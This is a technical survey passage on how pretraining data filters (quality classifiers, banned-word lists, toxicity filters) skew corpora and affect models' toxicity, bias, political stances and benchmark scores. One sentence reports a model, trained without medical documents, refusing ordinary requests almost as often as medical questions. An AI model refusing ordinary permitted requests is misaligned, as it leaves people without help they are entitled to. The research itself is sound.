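Some developers had avoided quality classifiers before anyone measured these effects. DeepMind's *Scaling Language Models* (2021), which introduced the 280-billion-parameter model Gopher, warns that a classifier trained on Wikipedia or on pages linked from Reddit could favour one demographic group or erase dialects. DeepMind instead used simple rules to remove pages with fewer than 50 or more than 100,000 words, pages with a lot of repetition, and pages with fewer than two of eight very common words, such as "the" and "with".

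Penedo, Malartic and colleagues (2023), in *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM*, adopted a similar principle, which they called "neutral filtering". The only trained filter they used was a language detector. Models trained on RefinedWeb alone did better on benchmarks than models trained on the Pile, whose web pages had been through a quality classifier. Other differences between the corpora could explain that result, but it showed that developers could build a competitive model without such a classifier. *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (2023) repeats the argument that trained filters can easily introduce or amplify bias.

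Gopher's rules affect some groups much more than others, although none of them mentions a topic or a group of people and rules are easier to inspect than a trained classifier. When Lucy and colleagues applied them to the websites in their study, the rules removed about 28% of all pages, but 47% of those about women's fashion and only 19% of those about law. They removed 42% of jewellery designers' pages and 16% of counsellors'. Fashion pages often list products beside photographs, and these lists may fail the rules because they are short and contain few words like "the" and "with". The language detector that RefinedWeb kept also affects groups unequally, given how such tools treat pages from Asia.

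Lists of banned words can do more damage than quality classifiers. C4's developers used one to remove pages with sexual or offensive vocabulary. Deas and colleagues' counts imply that this list removed 37% of the documents labelled as African American Language, but only about 8% of all documents. DeepMind and the developers of RefinedWeb avoided such lists. Penedo and colleagues noted that such lists can also block medical and legal pages.

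*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) examined two word lists, one of them C4's, and two trained classifiers. All four are harm filters for hateful, toxic or sexual text, so the results are not direct evidence about quality classifiers. Two linguistics students read 500 sentences from Common Crawl and would have kept 88.5% of the content that the filters flagged. Their agreement was moderate (Cohen's kappa 0.46). The sample deliberately included extra sentences on which the automated systems disagreed, so the 88.5% is not a general error rate.

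Among sentences that at least one of the four filters had flagged, the word list from C4 flagged 76.8% of those mentioning transgender people and 48.5% of those mentioning cisgender people. The list matches words regardless of context, so it can remove a sex educator's page along with pornography.

### Whether usefulness justifies a skew

The usual argument for accepting a skewed selection is that it produces a better model. Ziems and colleagues worry that filtering excludes communities and topics, but they acknowledge that it can make models safer and more capable at lower cost. A developer building a tool to answer science questions has good reason to prefer researchers' pages to those of dress shops.

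*QuRating* (2024) describes a filter trained on a language model's judgements of writing style, facts, required expertise and educational value. The developers used it to select 10% of the AboutMe pages by each criterion. Selecting for expertise kept 22% of pages by postdoctoral fellows, but 6% each of pages by quilters and by people who called themselves "mommy". Selecting for educational value kept 16% of pages about research and universities and 6% of those about women's fashion.

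They also trained models of 1.3 billion parameters on text selected from a separate corpus. Selecting for educational value raised the average score on ten tasks to 46.7, from 44.9 for randomly chosen text. That was about as good as training on 50% more random text.

However, the developers had included some randomness in the selection, as GPT-3's keep rule does, and this reduced the skew without lowering the average score. Taking only the highest-rated pages made the skew in the AboutMe sample far worse, and a model trained on text selected that way also averaged 46.7.

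Benchmarks may also miss the harm caused by a skew. Deas and colleagues point out that benchmarks rarely contain African American Language, so a model could get worse at understanding its speakers without scoring any lower. *QuRating* acknowledges this kind of gap, but notes that the unfiltered web is already very unrepresentative and that nobody has settled what a fair selection would look like. Lucy and colleagues observe that some people would rather not have their writing used to train a model at all, so being left out is not always a loss.

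These audits did not test how the skew affects a model, which largely determines how much it matters. Gururangan and colleagues suggest that GPT-3's stereotypes and misinformation are to be expected from a filter like this, but those problems could have other causes. *QuRating*'s developers trained models but did not check them for social bias. The other audits, which covered school newspapers, personal websites, African American Language and harm filters, did not include training a language model on the text that the filters kept.

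## Effects on toxicity, social bias and political stance, 2023–2026

To find out whether a filter changes what a model writes, researchers have to compare models, but developers of the early filtered models usually had only their own model's output to examine.

### Yuan 1.0 and slanted prompts

Wu and colleagues gave Yuan 1.0 two opening passages about the position of women in society. After the first, which stated that patriarchal culture was still dominant, the model generated an argument that a woman's standing depends on her ability to bear children. After the second, which stated that women made up 40% of the workforce and that more women could read than ever before, it generated an argument that women can do any job. When a prompt had no slant, the generated opinion could go either way. Wu and colleagues concluded that a model with no fixed bias is easy to steer and that the use of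 such models needs regulation.

These results don't show how Inspur's filter affected the model, because Inspur did not train a comparison model on unfiltered text. Language models learn to continue a text in the way it began, so a model trained on unfiltered text would probably have followed both prompts too.

Two continuations also can't establish that the model had no bias of its own. One model could express the hostile view in 20% of its continuations of neutral prompts and another in 40%, yet both might follow a strongly slanted prompt nearly every time. The difference would appear only in a large sample of continuations of neutral prompts, and only an ablation could link it to filtering.

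### A controlled comparison

For *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) trained 28 models of 1.5 billion parameters, varying the age of the data, its sources or the filter. They ran most of the filter experiments on a version of C4 without its usual banned-word filter. The models all trained for the same number of steps, about 185 billion tokens each, so a stricter filter reduced the variety of the text but not the amount of training.

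Longpre and colleagues filtered for quality with the linear classifier that Google had used for GLaM and PaLM, in a version where 0 is the best score and 1 the worst. For toxicity they used Perspective, a service from Google's sister company Jigsaw that scores text from 0 (harmless) to 1 (toxic). Perspective was trained on online comments that people had rated for obscenity, insults, threats and attacks on identity. They also tried inverse filters, which remove the best or the least toxic documents.

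They tested each model in three ways. After fine-tuning, it answered questions from about thirty datasets. After separate fine-tuning, it had to recognise hateful or offensive text in four test sets. Without fine-tuning, it continued prompts, and Perspective scored the continuations. Some prompts were harmless, some were toxic, and some mentioned gender, race or religion.

The table gives the average change for each filter, compared with a model trained on all of C4:

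| Documents removed | C4 kept | Question answering | Recognising toxicity | Writing toxic text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-quality score above 0.975 | 91% | +2.5% | −0.1% | +7.3% |
| Low-quality score above 0.95 | 84% | +1.0% | +1.1% | +10.4% |
| Low-quality score above 0.9 | 73% | +1.2% | +1.2% | +11.1% |
| Low-quality score above 0.7 | 46% | +0.7% | +1.8% | +9.6% |
| Low-quality score below 0.5 (inverse) | 73% | −3.1% | −0.9% | +9.7% |
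| Toxicity above 0.95 | 98% | +0.2% | −0.7% | 0.0% |
| Toxicity above 0.9 | 95% | −0.7% | −0.9% | −9.0% |
| Toxicity above 0.7 | 86% | −1.2% | −1.6% | −23.8% |
| Toxicity above 0.5 | 76% | −2.0% | −1.8% | −35.0% |
| Toxicity above 0.3 | 61% | −2.7% | −5.2% | −52.1% |
| Toxicity below 0.06 (inverse) | 92% | +1.7% | +1.4% | +15.6% |

The clearest result is that removing toxic documents makes a base model write less toxic text. Each model continued every prompt 25 times. With all of C4, 41.8% of the harmless prompts led to at least one toxic continuation, and with the strictest toxicity filter only 19.8% did. If every prompt carried the same risk, the chance $q$ of a toxic result in a single continuation would follow from

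$$1 - (1-q)^{25} = 0.418, \qquad q \approx 2.1\%.$$

The same calculation for the filtered model gives about 0.9%.

This test is partly circular, because Perspective was used both to select documents for removal and to score the continuations. Perspective wrongly flags some neutral text as toxic, and a model that has seen less of that text will produce less of it. Some of the improvement may therefore be a drop in text that Perspective flags but most readers would not mind. The effect is too large and too regular for this to explain all of it.

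But filtering made the model worse at recognising toxicity. With the strictest filter, ROC-AUC fell from 89.0% to 82.1% and from 84.2% to 75.6% on two test sets designed to be difficult, and by less than two points on the other two. The training data for these tests had separate labels, so Perspective's errors can't explain the loss in the same way.

Longpre and colleagues also tried C4's original list of banned words. The list removed 21% of the documents and reduced toxic writing by 25.6%, while Perspective achieved about the same reduction by removing only 14%. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) found that the list was more likely to remove pages containing words such as "lesbian" and "gay".

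Quality filtering improved question answering overall at every threshold, and the gain was largest when it removed only the worst 9% of documents. At that threshold, scores rose by 6.1% on biomedical questions and 6.4% on academic ones, but fell by 2.2% on questions about books. At the strictest threshold, the drop on book questions was 6.7%.

This is surprising, since the classifier scores books high and research papers low. The tests may partly explain it. Three of the four "biomedical" collections consist of school science questions, which ordinary web pages can help with, and the books category has only one collection.

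### How firm the quality filter's effect on toxicity is

All four quality filters seem to have made the models write more toxic text, but the inverse filter, which removed the best documents, seems to have done the same. Because opposite changes to the data had the same apparent effect, the evidence that quality filtering raises toxicity is weaker than it looks in the table. The unfiltered model may simply have had an unusually low toxicity score.

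Longpre and colleagues list two different sets of scores for a model trained on all of C4, one alongside the results for toxicity filters and the other alongside those for quality filters. After prompts that mention gender, race or religion, 3.9% of the model's continuations were toxic in one set and 3.4% in the other. For models trained on quality-filtered data, the figure was between 3.8% and 4.3%. Measured against the higher baseline, the quality filters' average effect on toxic writing falls from 7–11% to about 3–6%.

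The increase on harmless prompts is more convincing. Both baselines are at 41.8%, and the four quality filters gave between 44.0% and 46.0%. However, each filter setting has only one trained model, and the variation between training runs is unknown.

The prompts that mention gender, race or religion are the most relevant to social bias. On these prompts, the toxicity filter clearly reduced toxic continuations, from 3.9% to 1.2%, while the quality filter's effect is within the margin of error. Toxicity covers only one kind of bias, because a polite stereotype, such as assuming that a nurse is a woman, would not count as toxic.

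### Why the two filters pull in different directions

A quality filter can keep toxic text, because the classifier gives higher scores to text that resembles Wikipedia and books, and many well-written books contain swearing, violence and sex. In the Pile, books were the most toxic of the sources that Longpre and colleagues examined, and among those with the highest predicted quality. In C4, documents with high toxicity scores from Perspective were 2.5 times as long as average and had higher quality scores than less toxic documents.

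Much of the text that a quality filter removes, such as pages of shoe sizes or lists of special offers, is not toxic. The inverse toxicity filter removed the least toxic 8% of C4, which probably included many such pages. Like a quality filter, it made models better at answering questions and recognising toxicity, but it also made them generate more toxic text.

The results of removing whole sources from the Pile fit this explanation. Removing books reduced toxic writing by 6.2%, and removing Wikipedia increased it by 4.2%. A reference set that combines Wikipedia with books therefore favours two kinds of text with opposite effects on toxicity.

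This explains why a quality filter doesn't reduce toxicity, but not why it would increase toxicity. Longpre and colleagues found little difference in toxicity between documents the classifier rated high and low quality, so filtering should have left the share of toxic text about the same. They point out that a single quality score cannot explain the results.

The toxicity filter's harm to question answering must depend on the kind of text removed, not just the amount. The strictest quality filter kept only 46% of C4 and still improved the scores, while the strictest toxicity filter kept 61% and lowered them. If toxic documents tend to be long and well written, removing them also removes useful training material.

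### Corpora leave fingerprints in what models write

Mansour and Heckel (2024), in *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training*, tested whether a model's output reveals which corpus it was trained on. They called these traces "bias" in an early version of the paper, but changed the word because readers might take it to mean prejudice about race or gender, which they did not measure.

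A 160-million-parameter transformer trained to identify a text's source corpus chose correctly among C4, FineWeb and RefinedWeb 74.8% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing. All three corpora come from Common Crawl and were built with broadly similar filtering rules and deduplication. In distinguishing C4 from FineWeb, the classifier was right about 87% of the time, while two machine-learning researchers averaged 63%.

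Much of the difference is in layout. When Mansour and Heckel removed line breaks, lists and similar formatting, accuracy on C4 and FineWeb fell to 72.4%. Accuracy was 63.5% using only word frequencies, so vocabulary differs too. The corpora also differ in subject matter, and those filtered with a classifier or by perplexity contained much less advertising than C4, FineWeb and RefinedWeb.

Mansour and Heckel then generated text from three base models, each trained on a different corpus: RefinedWeb, FineWeb-Edu and the corpus from *DataComp-LM*. They started each text with a single token, so the model had almost no guidance about what to write. A classifier trained only on the original corpora identified which corpus the model had been trained on 89.2% of the time, close to its 89.8% accuracy on the original texts.

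The paper prints two samples from each model, which illustrate the differences. One of the RefinedWeb model's samples is an estate agent's advertisement for a house, with an invitation to call for a viewing. The FineWeb-Edu model's samples are about blood vessels and DNA. Two samples per model are too few to show how often each writes advertisements, but they are what one would expect from the training data.

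Another experiment suggests that base models also reproduce the proportions of their training sources. Mansour and Heckel generated 2,048 texts from each of two models trained on known mixtures of web pages, books, code and other text, then used a classifier to estimate each text's source. The estimated shares were close to the true ones, although the classifier sometimes confused C4 with other web text. A filter that halves the share of advertisements in the training data might therefore roughly halve their share among a base model's unprompted texts.

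These results show that the choice of corpus changes what a base model writes, but they don't isolate the effect of the quality filter. The three models also differ in size and training, and the *DataComp-LM* corpus is easy to recognise partly because its text extractor adds many line breaks.

Comparing FineWeb with FineWeb-Edu comes closer to isolating the effect of a classifier, because the two differ only in the educational filter. Mansour and Heckel trained a small model on 3.2 billion tokens from each and measured perplexity, where lower is better. On FineWeb-Edu text, the model trained on filtered data scored 23.7 and the one trained on unfiltered data scored 28.9. On ordinary FineWeb text, the filtered-data model did worse, scoring 45.1 against 34.4. The filter thus shifted the model's probabilities toward educational text and made it much worse at predicting ordinary web pages. Mansour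 and Heckel did not generate text from this pair of models.

### Political stances in the data and in the models

Filters that change what base models write about might also change the opinions the models express. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev et al., 2025) compared the political content of four pretraining corpora with the stances of models trained on them. The corpora were RefinedWeb, the Pile and the two used for Olmo 3: a broad collection and a smaller, more selective one for the last part of pretraining.

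Language models labelled 175,000 to 474,000 randomly sampled documents from each corpus as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. About 5% had a political leaning. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every corpus, by between 1.66 and 2.55 to 1. In a test on news articles, the models missed more left-leaning than right-leaning articles, so the true imbalance may be larger.

They then measured stances on eight issues, such as migration, the welfare state and environmental protection. If $S$ documents support a policy and $O$ oppose it, the corpus's stance is

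$$\frac{S-O}{S+O},$$

which runs from −1 to 1. For the models, Ceron and colleagues used 239 statements from European websites that help voters choose a party. They put each statement in 72 different ways and sampled 30 answers to each version, because models often change their answer when the wording changes.

Pairs of pretraining corpora had an average correlation of 0.96 between their stances on the eight issues. The models' stances correlated with those of their training data at 0.88 on average, counting the later versions of Olmo 3 as well as the base models. The weakest correlation was 0.66, between the Pile and Pythia, the model trained on it. This correlation was not statistically significant, and Pythia gave many invalid answers.

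The 0.96 figure suggests that curation has little effect on a corpus's overall political direction. RefinedWeb's developers avoided quality classifiers, while the Pile combined classifier-filtered web pages with books, research papers and court opinions, yet the policy stances in the two corpora were much the same. Olmo 3's two corpora also had similar ratios of left-leaning to right-leaning documents, 1.77 and 1.66, although one was more selective.

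However, this comparison does not isolate the effect of filtering, because the corpora also differ in their sources and dates, and none is an unfiltered copy of another. If every pipeline shifted the text in the same direction, the corpora would still resemble one another, and the correlation would not show the shift.

Stances that correlate highly across corpora can also differ in strength. If one corpus had exactly half the stance of another on every issue, the two would still correlate at 1. Ceron and colleagues found, for example, that RefinedWeb and the Pile leaned the same way as Olmo 3's two corpora on free-market economic policy, but that the strength of the stance differed by a factor of about two.

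The 0.88 has a related weakness. Because the corpora are so alike, a model's stances will match those of corpora it never saw. If a model correlates at 0.88 with its own corpus, and that corpus correlates at 0.96 with another, the model's correlation with the other corpus must be at least

$$0.88 \times 0.96 - \sqrt{(1-0.88^2)(1-0.96^2)} \approx 0.71.$$

It could be as high as 0.98. A model's stances could therefore come from its particular training data or from opinions common across the English-language web, and eight issues are too few to tell which. Ceron and colleagues describe the link as an association and do not claim that changing the data would change the models' stances in proportion.

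### Filtering aimed at one subject

Filtering has a much clearer effect when it targets a particular subject. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) tests whether filtering can keep models from learning medicine while preserving their knowledge of related subjects such as biology. Rathi and Radford used medicine as a proxy for dangerous knowledge because the models they could train were too small to learn much dangerous knowledge anyway.

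Researchers trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on FineWeb-Edu, with and without medical text. One filter removed whole documents, while another worked on individual tokens, so it could remove a medical sentence from a history article and keep the rest. In the strongest version, a placeholder replaced each medical token, and the model was not trained to predict the missing token.

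For the largest model, removing tokens reduced performance on medical text as much as cutting the training computation by a factor of more than 7,000, while removing whole documents was equivalent to cutting it by a factor of about 30. The filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions, and the output of one described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. Scores on other subjects hardly changed, apart from a slight loss in biology with the token filters.

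A quality filter rarely removes a subject so completely. Product pages still made up 2.8% of the tokens after the fastText filter that Wettig and colleagues tested. In a trillion-token corpus, that is 28 billion tokens, enough for a model to learn how shops describe their goods. Political views are even harder to remove by accident because they appear in news, blogs, essays and comments.

### What remains after post-training

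Most people use assistants rather than base models, so an effect of filtering matters most if it survives post-training. The effect Rathi and Radford found was still present in exam scores and written answers after they trained the models to follow instructions or chat. Further training on medical text could restore the missing ability, but a model pretrained with token removal needed 13 times as much text as one whose medical knowledge they had tried to erase after pretraining.

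Longpre and colleagues measured question answering and toxicity recognition only after fine-tuning, so some of the differences they found also survived it. But they fine-tuned the models for single tasks, which is much narrower than making an assistant, and they tested only base models for toxic writing.

Training models to follow instructions weakened the traces of their pretraining data, but much of the signal remained. Mansour and Heckel's classifier, choosing between two corpora, identified the source of 97.4% of texts from base models and 89.1% of texts from instruction-trained versions, compared with 50% for guessing. However, Mansour and Heckel again started each text with a single token, and an assistant answering a real question may show less of its pretraining.

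Olmo 3 is the only model for which Ceron and colleagues could compare the political stances of successive versions with the data for each training stage. The base model and the later versions leaned the same way on every issue, and the later ones mostly had stronger stances. The stances may have persisted from pretraining, but post-training could also have taught them again, because the post-training data leaned the same way, with between 4 and 6 left-leaning documents for each right-leaning one.

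Post-training can even reverse the effect of training data on toxicity. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) reports that base models wrote more toxic text as the share of toxic training data rose from 0% to 20%. But after steering, which shifts a model's internal values away from those linked to toxic text, a model trained with 10% toxic data was less toxic than a steered model trained on clean data. Fine-tuning and training on human preferences also worked better on models trained on toxic data. This fits Longpre and colleagues' finding that such models are better at recognising toxicity, which may help later training reduce it.

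Rathi and Radford found a different pattern when they trained their models to refuse medical questions. The model trained with token removal refused these questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, and still answered ordinary requests. They suggest that the model only had to detect unfamiliar words, whereas toxicity often depends on how a writer uses familiar ones. The model trained without medical documents refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical questions.

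None of these studies trained two base models that differed only in a general quality filter or an advertisement filter, turned both into assistants, and compared the assistants' toxicity, social bias or political stances. The toxicity results make it risky to guess the outcome from base models alone. A base model trained on few advertisements may write fewer of them, but it could also be worse at recognising a sales pitch during later training meant to discourage them.

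## 2024: classifiers trained on language models' judgements raise benchmark scores

Until 2024, most published quality classifiers learned to recognise text that resembled Wikipedia, books or popular links. Two open projects released in June 2024 used other definitions of quality. Hugging Face trained a classifier to predict how a language model would rate a page's educational value. *DataComp-LM* kept the older kind of classifier but used answers to questions and instructions as the reference text. Both filters raised benchmark scores, and later developers have borrowed heavily from them.

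Meta and Microsoft had already done something similar without releasing their classifiers or filtered data. Hugging Face's *FineWeb* quotes Meta's statement that it used Llama 2 to help build the quality classifiers for Llama 3. The paper also quotes a description of the data for Microsoft's Phi-3 as web pages filtered by "educational level".

### FineWeb-Edu and the 0-to-5 scale

Hugging Face started from FineWeb, its corpus of 15 trillion tokens from 96 Common Crawl snapshots. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, took 460,000 pages from one snapshot and had Llama-3-70B-Instruct, a Meta model with 70 billion parameters, grade their value for teaching schoolchildren. The prompt sets out five points that a page can earn:

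| Point | Condition, in brief |
|---|---|
| First | Has some basic information on an educational topic, even among advertisements |
| Second | Covers matters relevant to education, but superficially or in a disorganised way |
| Third | Is coherent and introduces key ideas from school curricula |
| Fourth | Resembles a textbook chapter or tutorial, with little irrelevant material |
| Fifth | Is outstanding for teaching children, with detailed reasoning and nothing off the subject |

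The model wrote a justification of up to 100 words and then gave the total. Penedo and colleagues found that this worked better than a single overall rating. They specified school level because the model might otherwise have favoured highly technical pages, such as research paper abstracts.

The scale makes more sense as a series of levels than as a sum of points, since the second point describes a disorganised page and the third a coherent one. Advertising counts against a page only indirectly, and a page can earn the third point despite some extraneous material. A good lesson that ends in a sales pitch could therefore pass, whereas InternLM2's annotators would have had to mark it as low quality.

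One of the dataset's developers said that 70% of the graded pages scored below 2. The developer was replying to *Do you have samples with scores in 0-1.5 range?*, in which RASMUS asked for low-scoring examples to help train a Finnish classifier.

Grading the whole corpus with a 70-billion-parameter model would have cost far too much, so Penedo and colleagues trained a small classifier to imitate the grades. An embedding model, which is a small transformer similar to BERT, turns page $x$ into a vector $e(x)$. Linear regression then predicts the grade:

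$$\hat{s}(x) = w \cdot e(x) + b.$$

Penedo and colleagues trained only the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ on 410,000 of the graded pages, and left the embedding model unchanged. They rounded the classifier's output to a whole number and kept pages that scored at least 3.

The classifier had an F1 of 82% at this threshold on the other 50,000 pages, measured against Llama's grades. Hugging Face also tried two other language models as graders, and a jury of all three, but found Llama alone the most reliable.

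The filter removed 92% of FineWeb and left 1.3 trillion tokens, which Hugging Face released as FineWeb-Edu. It also released a 5.4-trillion-token version that used a threshold of 2.

### What rose and what fell

Penedo and colleagues trained models of 1.7 billion parameters on 350 billion tokens from either FineWeb or FineWeb-Edu. The educational filter raised the score on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, from 33% to 37%. Guessing would give 25%, so the margin above guessing grew by half. The score on ARC's school science questions rose from 46% to 57%. The model trained on FineWeb-Edu reached 33.6% on MMLU after 38 billion tokens, while one trained on Matrix, the next-best open corpus on this test, needed about 300 billion.

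Hugging Face reports that the score on HellaSwag, the passage-ending test, dropped slightly in the 350-billion-token run. In shorter runs, thresholds above 3 further raised scores on knowledge and reasoning tests but significantly lowered scores on HellaSwag and PIQA, which asks how to carry out everyday physical tasks. The threshold of 3 was a compromise between these two groups of tests, and developers who cared only about exam questions might have chosen a higher one.

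The losses match what the filter removed. Penedo and colleagues compared topics in 50,000 pages from each corpus and found that the filter strongly favoured education, history and politics. It reduced the shares of business, entertainment, travel and property.

They also measured how well models trained on each corpus predicted other text. The FineWeb-Edu model did better on research papers (a perplexity of 10.2 against 12.2) and worse on ordinary web pages (18.3 against 14.5) and Reddit posts (29.9 against 23.8). On Wikipedia, it did better on articles about the performing arts (13.3 against 14.3) but much worse on articles about sport (14.7 against 11.3).

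The filter also changed how the data refers to social groups. In FineWeb, words for religions tended to occur with words about dating, as in "christian dating". In FineWeb-Edu, "man" was associated with "king" and "woman" with "pregnancy". Penedo and colleagues counted these associations in the text but did not test whether the models learned them.

Developers were still using FineWeb-Edu two years later. *EngGPT2* (2026) lists it among a new model's training data, along with FineMath, a collection of mathematical pages. FineMath's developers used a similar classifier, trained on a million pages graded from 0 to 5 for clear logic and step-by-step solutions.

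### A contest with fixed training

*DataComp-LM* holds the model and training settings constant, unlike most comparisons between corpora. Its pool contains 240 trillion tokens of text extracted from all Common Crawl pages collected before 2023. Entrants receive a random part of the pool, choose which documents to keep, and train a model with prescribed code and settings. There are five scales, with models of 412 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

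The finished model takes 53 tests. The main score averages 22 of them that give steady results even for small models. For each test, if $a$ is the model's accuracy and $g$ the accuracy expected from guessing, the score is

$$\frac{a-g}{1-g}.$$

A model that gets 40% on a four-option multiple-choice test therefore scores 0.2, or 20 on the 0-to-100 scale used below.

Small models' scores predicted larger models' scores well. Across ten ways of selecting data, scores at 6.9 billion parameters had a correlation of 0.98 with scores at 2.8 billion and 0.84 with scores at 412 million.

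The developers of *DataComp-LM* then compared several filters on pages that had already passed RefinedWeb's hand-written rules. These are the main scores for models of 1.4 billion parameters:

| Filter | Score |
|---|---|
| No further filter | 27.5 |
| Pages that other pages link to most (PageRank) | 26.1 |
| Removal of pages with similar meaning | 27.1 |
| Linear classifier on embeddings | 27.2 |
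| A language model asked whether the page is useful (AskLLM) | 28.6 |
| Low perplexity | 29.0 |
| Correct words often among a model's top guesses | 29.2 |
| fastText trained on instructions and explanations | 30.2 |

A fastText classifier that used single words and pairs of words performed best. A classifier built on embeddings, which capture context, did slightly worse than using no filter. A more sophisticated classifier evidently does not always select better text. In a separate check, the filters' agreement with human ratings did not predict how well they selected text either.

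### The winning reference set

The winning classifier learned from about 200,000 positive examples and an equal number of random web pages. Some positive examples came from OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of instructions and answers mostly generated by language models. The others were high-scoring posts from Explain Like I'm Five, a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations.

To find out how much this choice mattered, the developers of *DataComp-LM* trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on text selected with different reference sets and keep fractions:

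| Reference set | Pages kept | Main score | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHermes and Explain Like I'm Five | 10% | 41.0 | 29.2 |
| OpenHermes and Explain Like I'm Five | 15% | 39.8 | 27.2 |
| OpenHermes and Explain Like I'm Five | 20% | 38.7 | 24.2 |
| Wikipedia, books and Reddit links, as for GPT-3 | 10% | 37.5 | 24.4 |
| Wikipedia | 10% | 35.7 | 27.0 |
| Reddit links | 10% | 34.7 | 25.0 |

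A model of the same size trained on RefinedWeb, without a quality classifier, had a main score of 36.9. The older reference sets gave little or no improvement over this score, while the new one added about four points. This is good evidence that the choice of positive examples can matter more than the decision to use a classifier.

The evidence for keeping exactly 10% is weaker. Keeping 15% gave a slightly higher average across all 53 tests (21.5 against 21.4). Most of the MMLU scores are too close to chance to rank the filters, and the developers could not explore much of the variation between training runs.

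They checked for leaked test questions by removing passages that matched questions in MMLU and HellaSwag and training again. The MMLU score rose from 51.8% to 52.7% and the HellaSwag score from 77.9% to 78.4%, so copied questions are unlikely to explain the gain. The filter may still favour pages that resemble the tests in other ways.

Adding trusted sources stopped helping once the web pages were filtered well enough. The developers replaced a third of the training mix with Wikipedia, books, research papers and similar text. This raised a small model's main score from 23.7 to 25.9 when the rest of the mix was C4, but lowered it from 31.1 to 29.9 when the rest was their own filtered pages.

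For its largest run, DataComp-LM combined 3.8 trillion tokens of filtered pages with code and mathematics and trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 2.6 trillion tokens. The model scored 63.7% on MMLU, at the time the best result for a model trained on public data, up from MAP-Neo's 57.1%. Meta's Llama 3 8B scored 66.2% but took 6.6 times as much computation to train. The score isn't due to the filter alone, because 30% of the text in the last phase of training was mathematical.

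A fairer comparison with FineWeb-Edu used 7-billion-parameter models trained on 280 billion tokens of each corpus. The *DataComp-LM* model scored 50.8% on MMLU and the FineWeb-Edu model 37.3%. The corpora still differ in text extraction and deduplication as well as in the classifier.

The developers found no sign that choosing pages that resemble instructions left less for later instruction training to add. After that training, their model scored 16.6 on AlpacaEval, which compares assistants' answers, against 10.4 for Google's Gemma and 22.9 for Llama 3. They included no assistant trained on unfiltered pages, so these scores are little evidence of how the filter changed the answers.

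### Combining classifiers to recover lost pages

Both filters discard about 90% of their pool. In *Nemotron-CC*, Su, Kong and colleagues (2024) reported that around 80% of each remaining corpus is near-duplicates, which leaves 0.2 trillion unique tokens in FineWeb-Edu and 1 trillion in the *DataComp-LM* corpus. A developer training on 15 trillion tokens, as Meta did for Llama 3.1, would have to repeat the filtered text many times, and earlier research had found diminishing returns after four passes.

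Su and colleagues at NVIDIA ran the FineWeb-Edu classifier and the fastText classifier on the same crawl. Of the 11.4 million pages that at least one classifier accepted, both accepted only 10.1%, the FineWeb-Edu classifier alone accepted 35.4%, and the fastText classifier alone accepted 54.4%. The fastText classifier therefore rejected 78% of the pages that the FineWeb-Edu classifier accepted.

The classifiers also favoured different sites. Dictionaries and the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* ranked high among the FineWeb-Edu classifier's choices, while the fastText classifier chose many pages from LiveJournal, a blogging site, and from sites for fan fiction and film listings. The thousand sites with the most pages chosen by the FineWeb-Edu classifier also included one whose name advertises wholesale Adidas shoes. Su and colleagues don't describe its pages, but the name suggests that the classifier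 can rate some spam as educational.

Such a small overlap could mean that each classifier misses a lot of good text, or that each accepts a lot of poor text. Su and colleagues assumed the classifiers were missing good text, so they combined three. Two were new versions of the educational classifier, one trained on grades from a Mistral model and the other on grades from NVIDIA's 340-billion-parameter model. The third was the fastText classifier from *DataComp-LM*.

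They ranked all the pages by each classifier's score and divided each ranking into 20 equal groups, numbered from 0 to 19. If $r_1$, $r_2$ and $r_3$ are a page's three group numbers, its final rank is

$$q = \max(r_1, r_2, r_3).$$

A page that one classifier puts in the top 5% therefore gets the top rank even if the other two put it at the bottom. The top group would hold 5% of pages if the classifiers agreed perfectly, and $1 - 0.95^3 \approx 14.3\%$ if their rankings were unrelated. It held 12.6% of tokens. Shares of tokens and pages are not quite comparable, but the figure suggests that the classifiers agreed very little about the best pages.

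Taking the maximum lets a bad page in if even one classifier mistakenly rates it highly. To see whether this spoiled the selection, Su and colleagues trained 8-billion-parameter models on the text that each method rated as high quality. The combined method selected 25% of the text, and the model trained on it averaged 59.4 across ten tests. The FineWeb-Edu classifier selected 8%, and its model averaged 59.0. The fastText classifier selected 11%, and its model averaged 58.4.

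The combined method's lead over fastText comes from a single test, Social IQA, which asks about everyday social situations. The fastText model scored 33.9%, about the same as guessing, while the combined model scored 45.7%. Across the other nine tests, the fastText model was slightly ahead, at 60.9 against 60.5. Combining the classifiers therefore more than doubled the amount of usable text without clearly lowering scores, but it probably didn't improve the text's quality.

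Su and colleagues also stopped applying hand-written rules to highly rated pages, because the rules had been removing 18.1% of the text that the FineWeb-Edu classifier rated highly. This change raised the MMLU score from 54.1% to 57.5%, although the average on other tests fell from 60.9 to 60.6.

The finished corpus has 6.3 trillion tokens. Of these, 4.4 trillion are unique text from the web and 1.9 trillion are text that a language model rewrote or generated from web pages. The table compares it with the earlier corpora, using models trained for a trillion tokens with the same extra sources:

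| Corpus | Total tokens (trillions) | Unique web tokens (trillions) | MMLU (%) | HellaSwag (%) | Average of ten tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu, threshold 3 | 1.3 | 0.2 | 42.9 | 70.7 | 53.2 |
| FineWeb-Edu, threshold 2 | 5.4 | 1.1 | 42.4 | 75.4 | 53.2 |
| *DataComp-LM* | 3.8 | 1.0 | 53.4 | 76.3 | 57.0 |
| Nemotron-CC, all | 6.3 | 4.4 | 53.0 | 75.9 | 57.8 |
| Nemotron-CC, best part | 1.1 | 0.6 | 59.0 | 76.6 | 60.1 |

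The full corpus matched the scores of the one from *DataComp-LM* and contains over four times as much unique web text. The best part scored higher, but nearly half of it is generated questions and answers, so its scores can't be credited to the classifiers alone. The two FineWeb-Edu rows show the same trade-off as before. The stricter threshold lowered the HellaSwag score by almost five points and raised the MMLU score by half a point.

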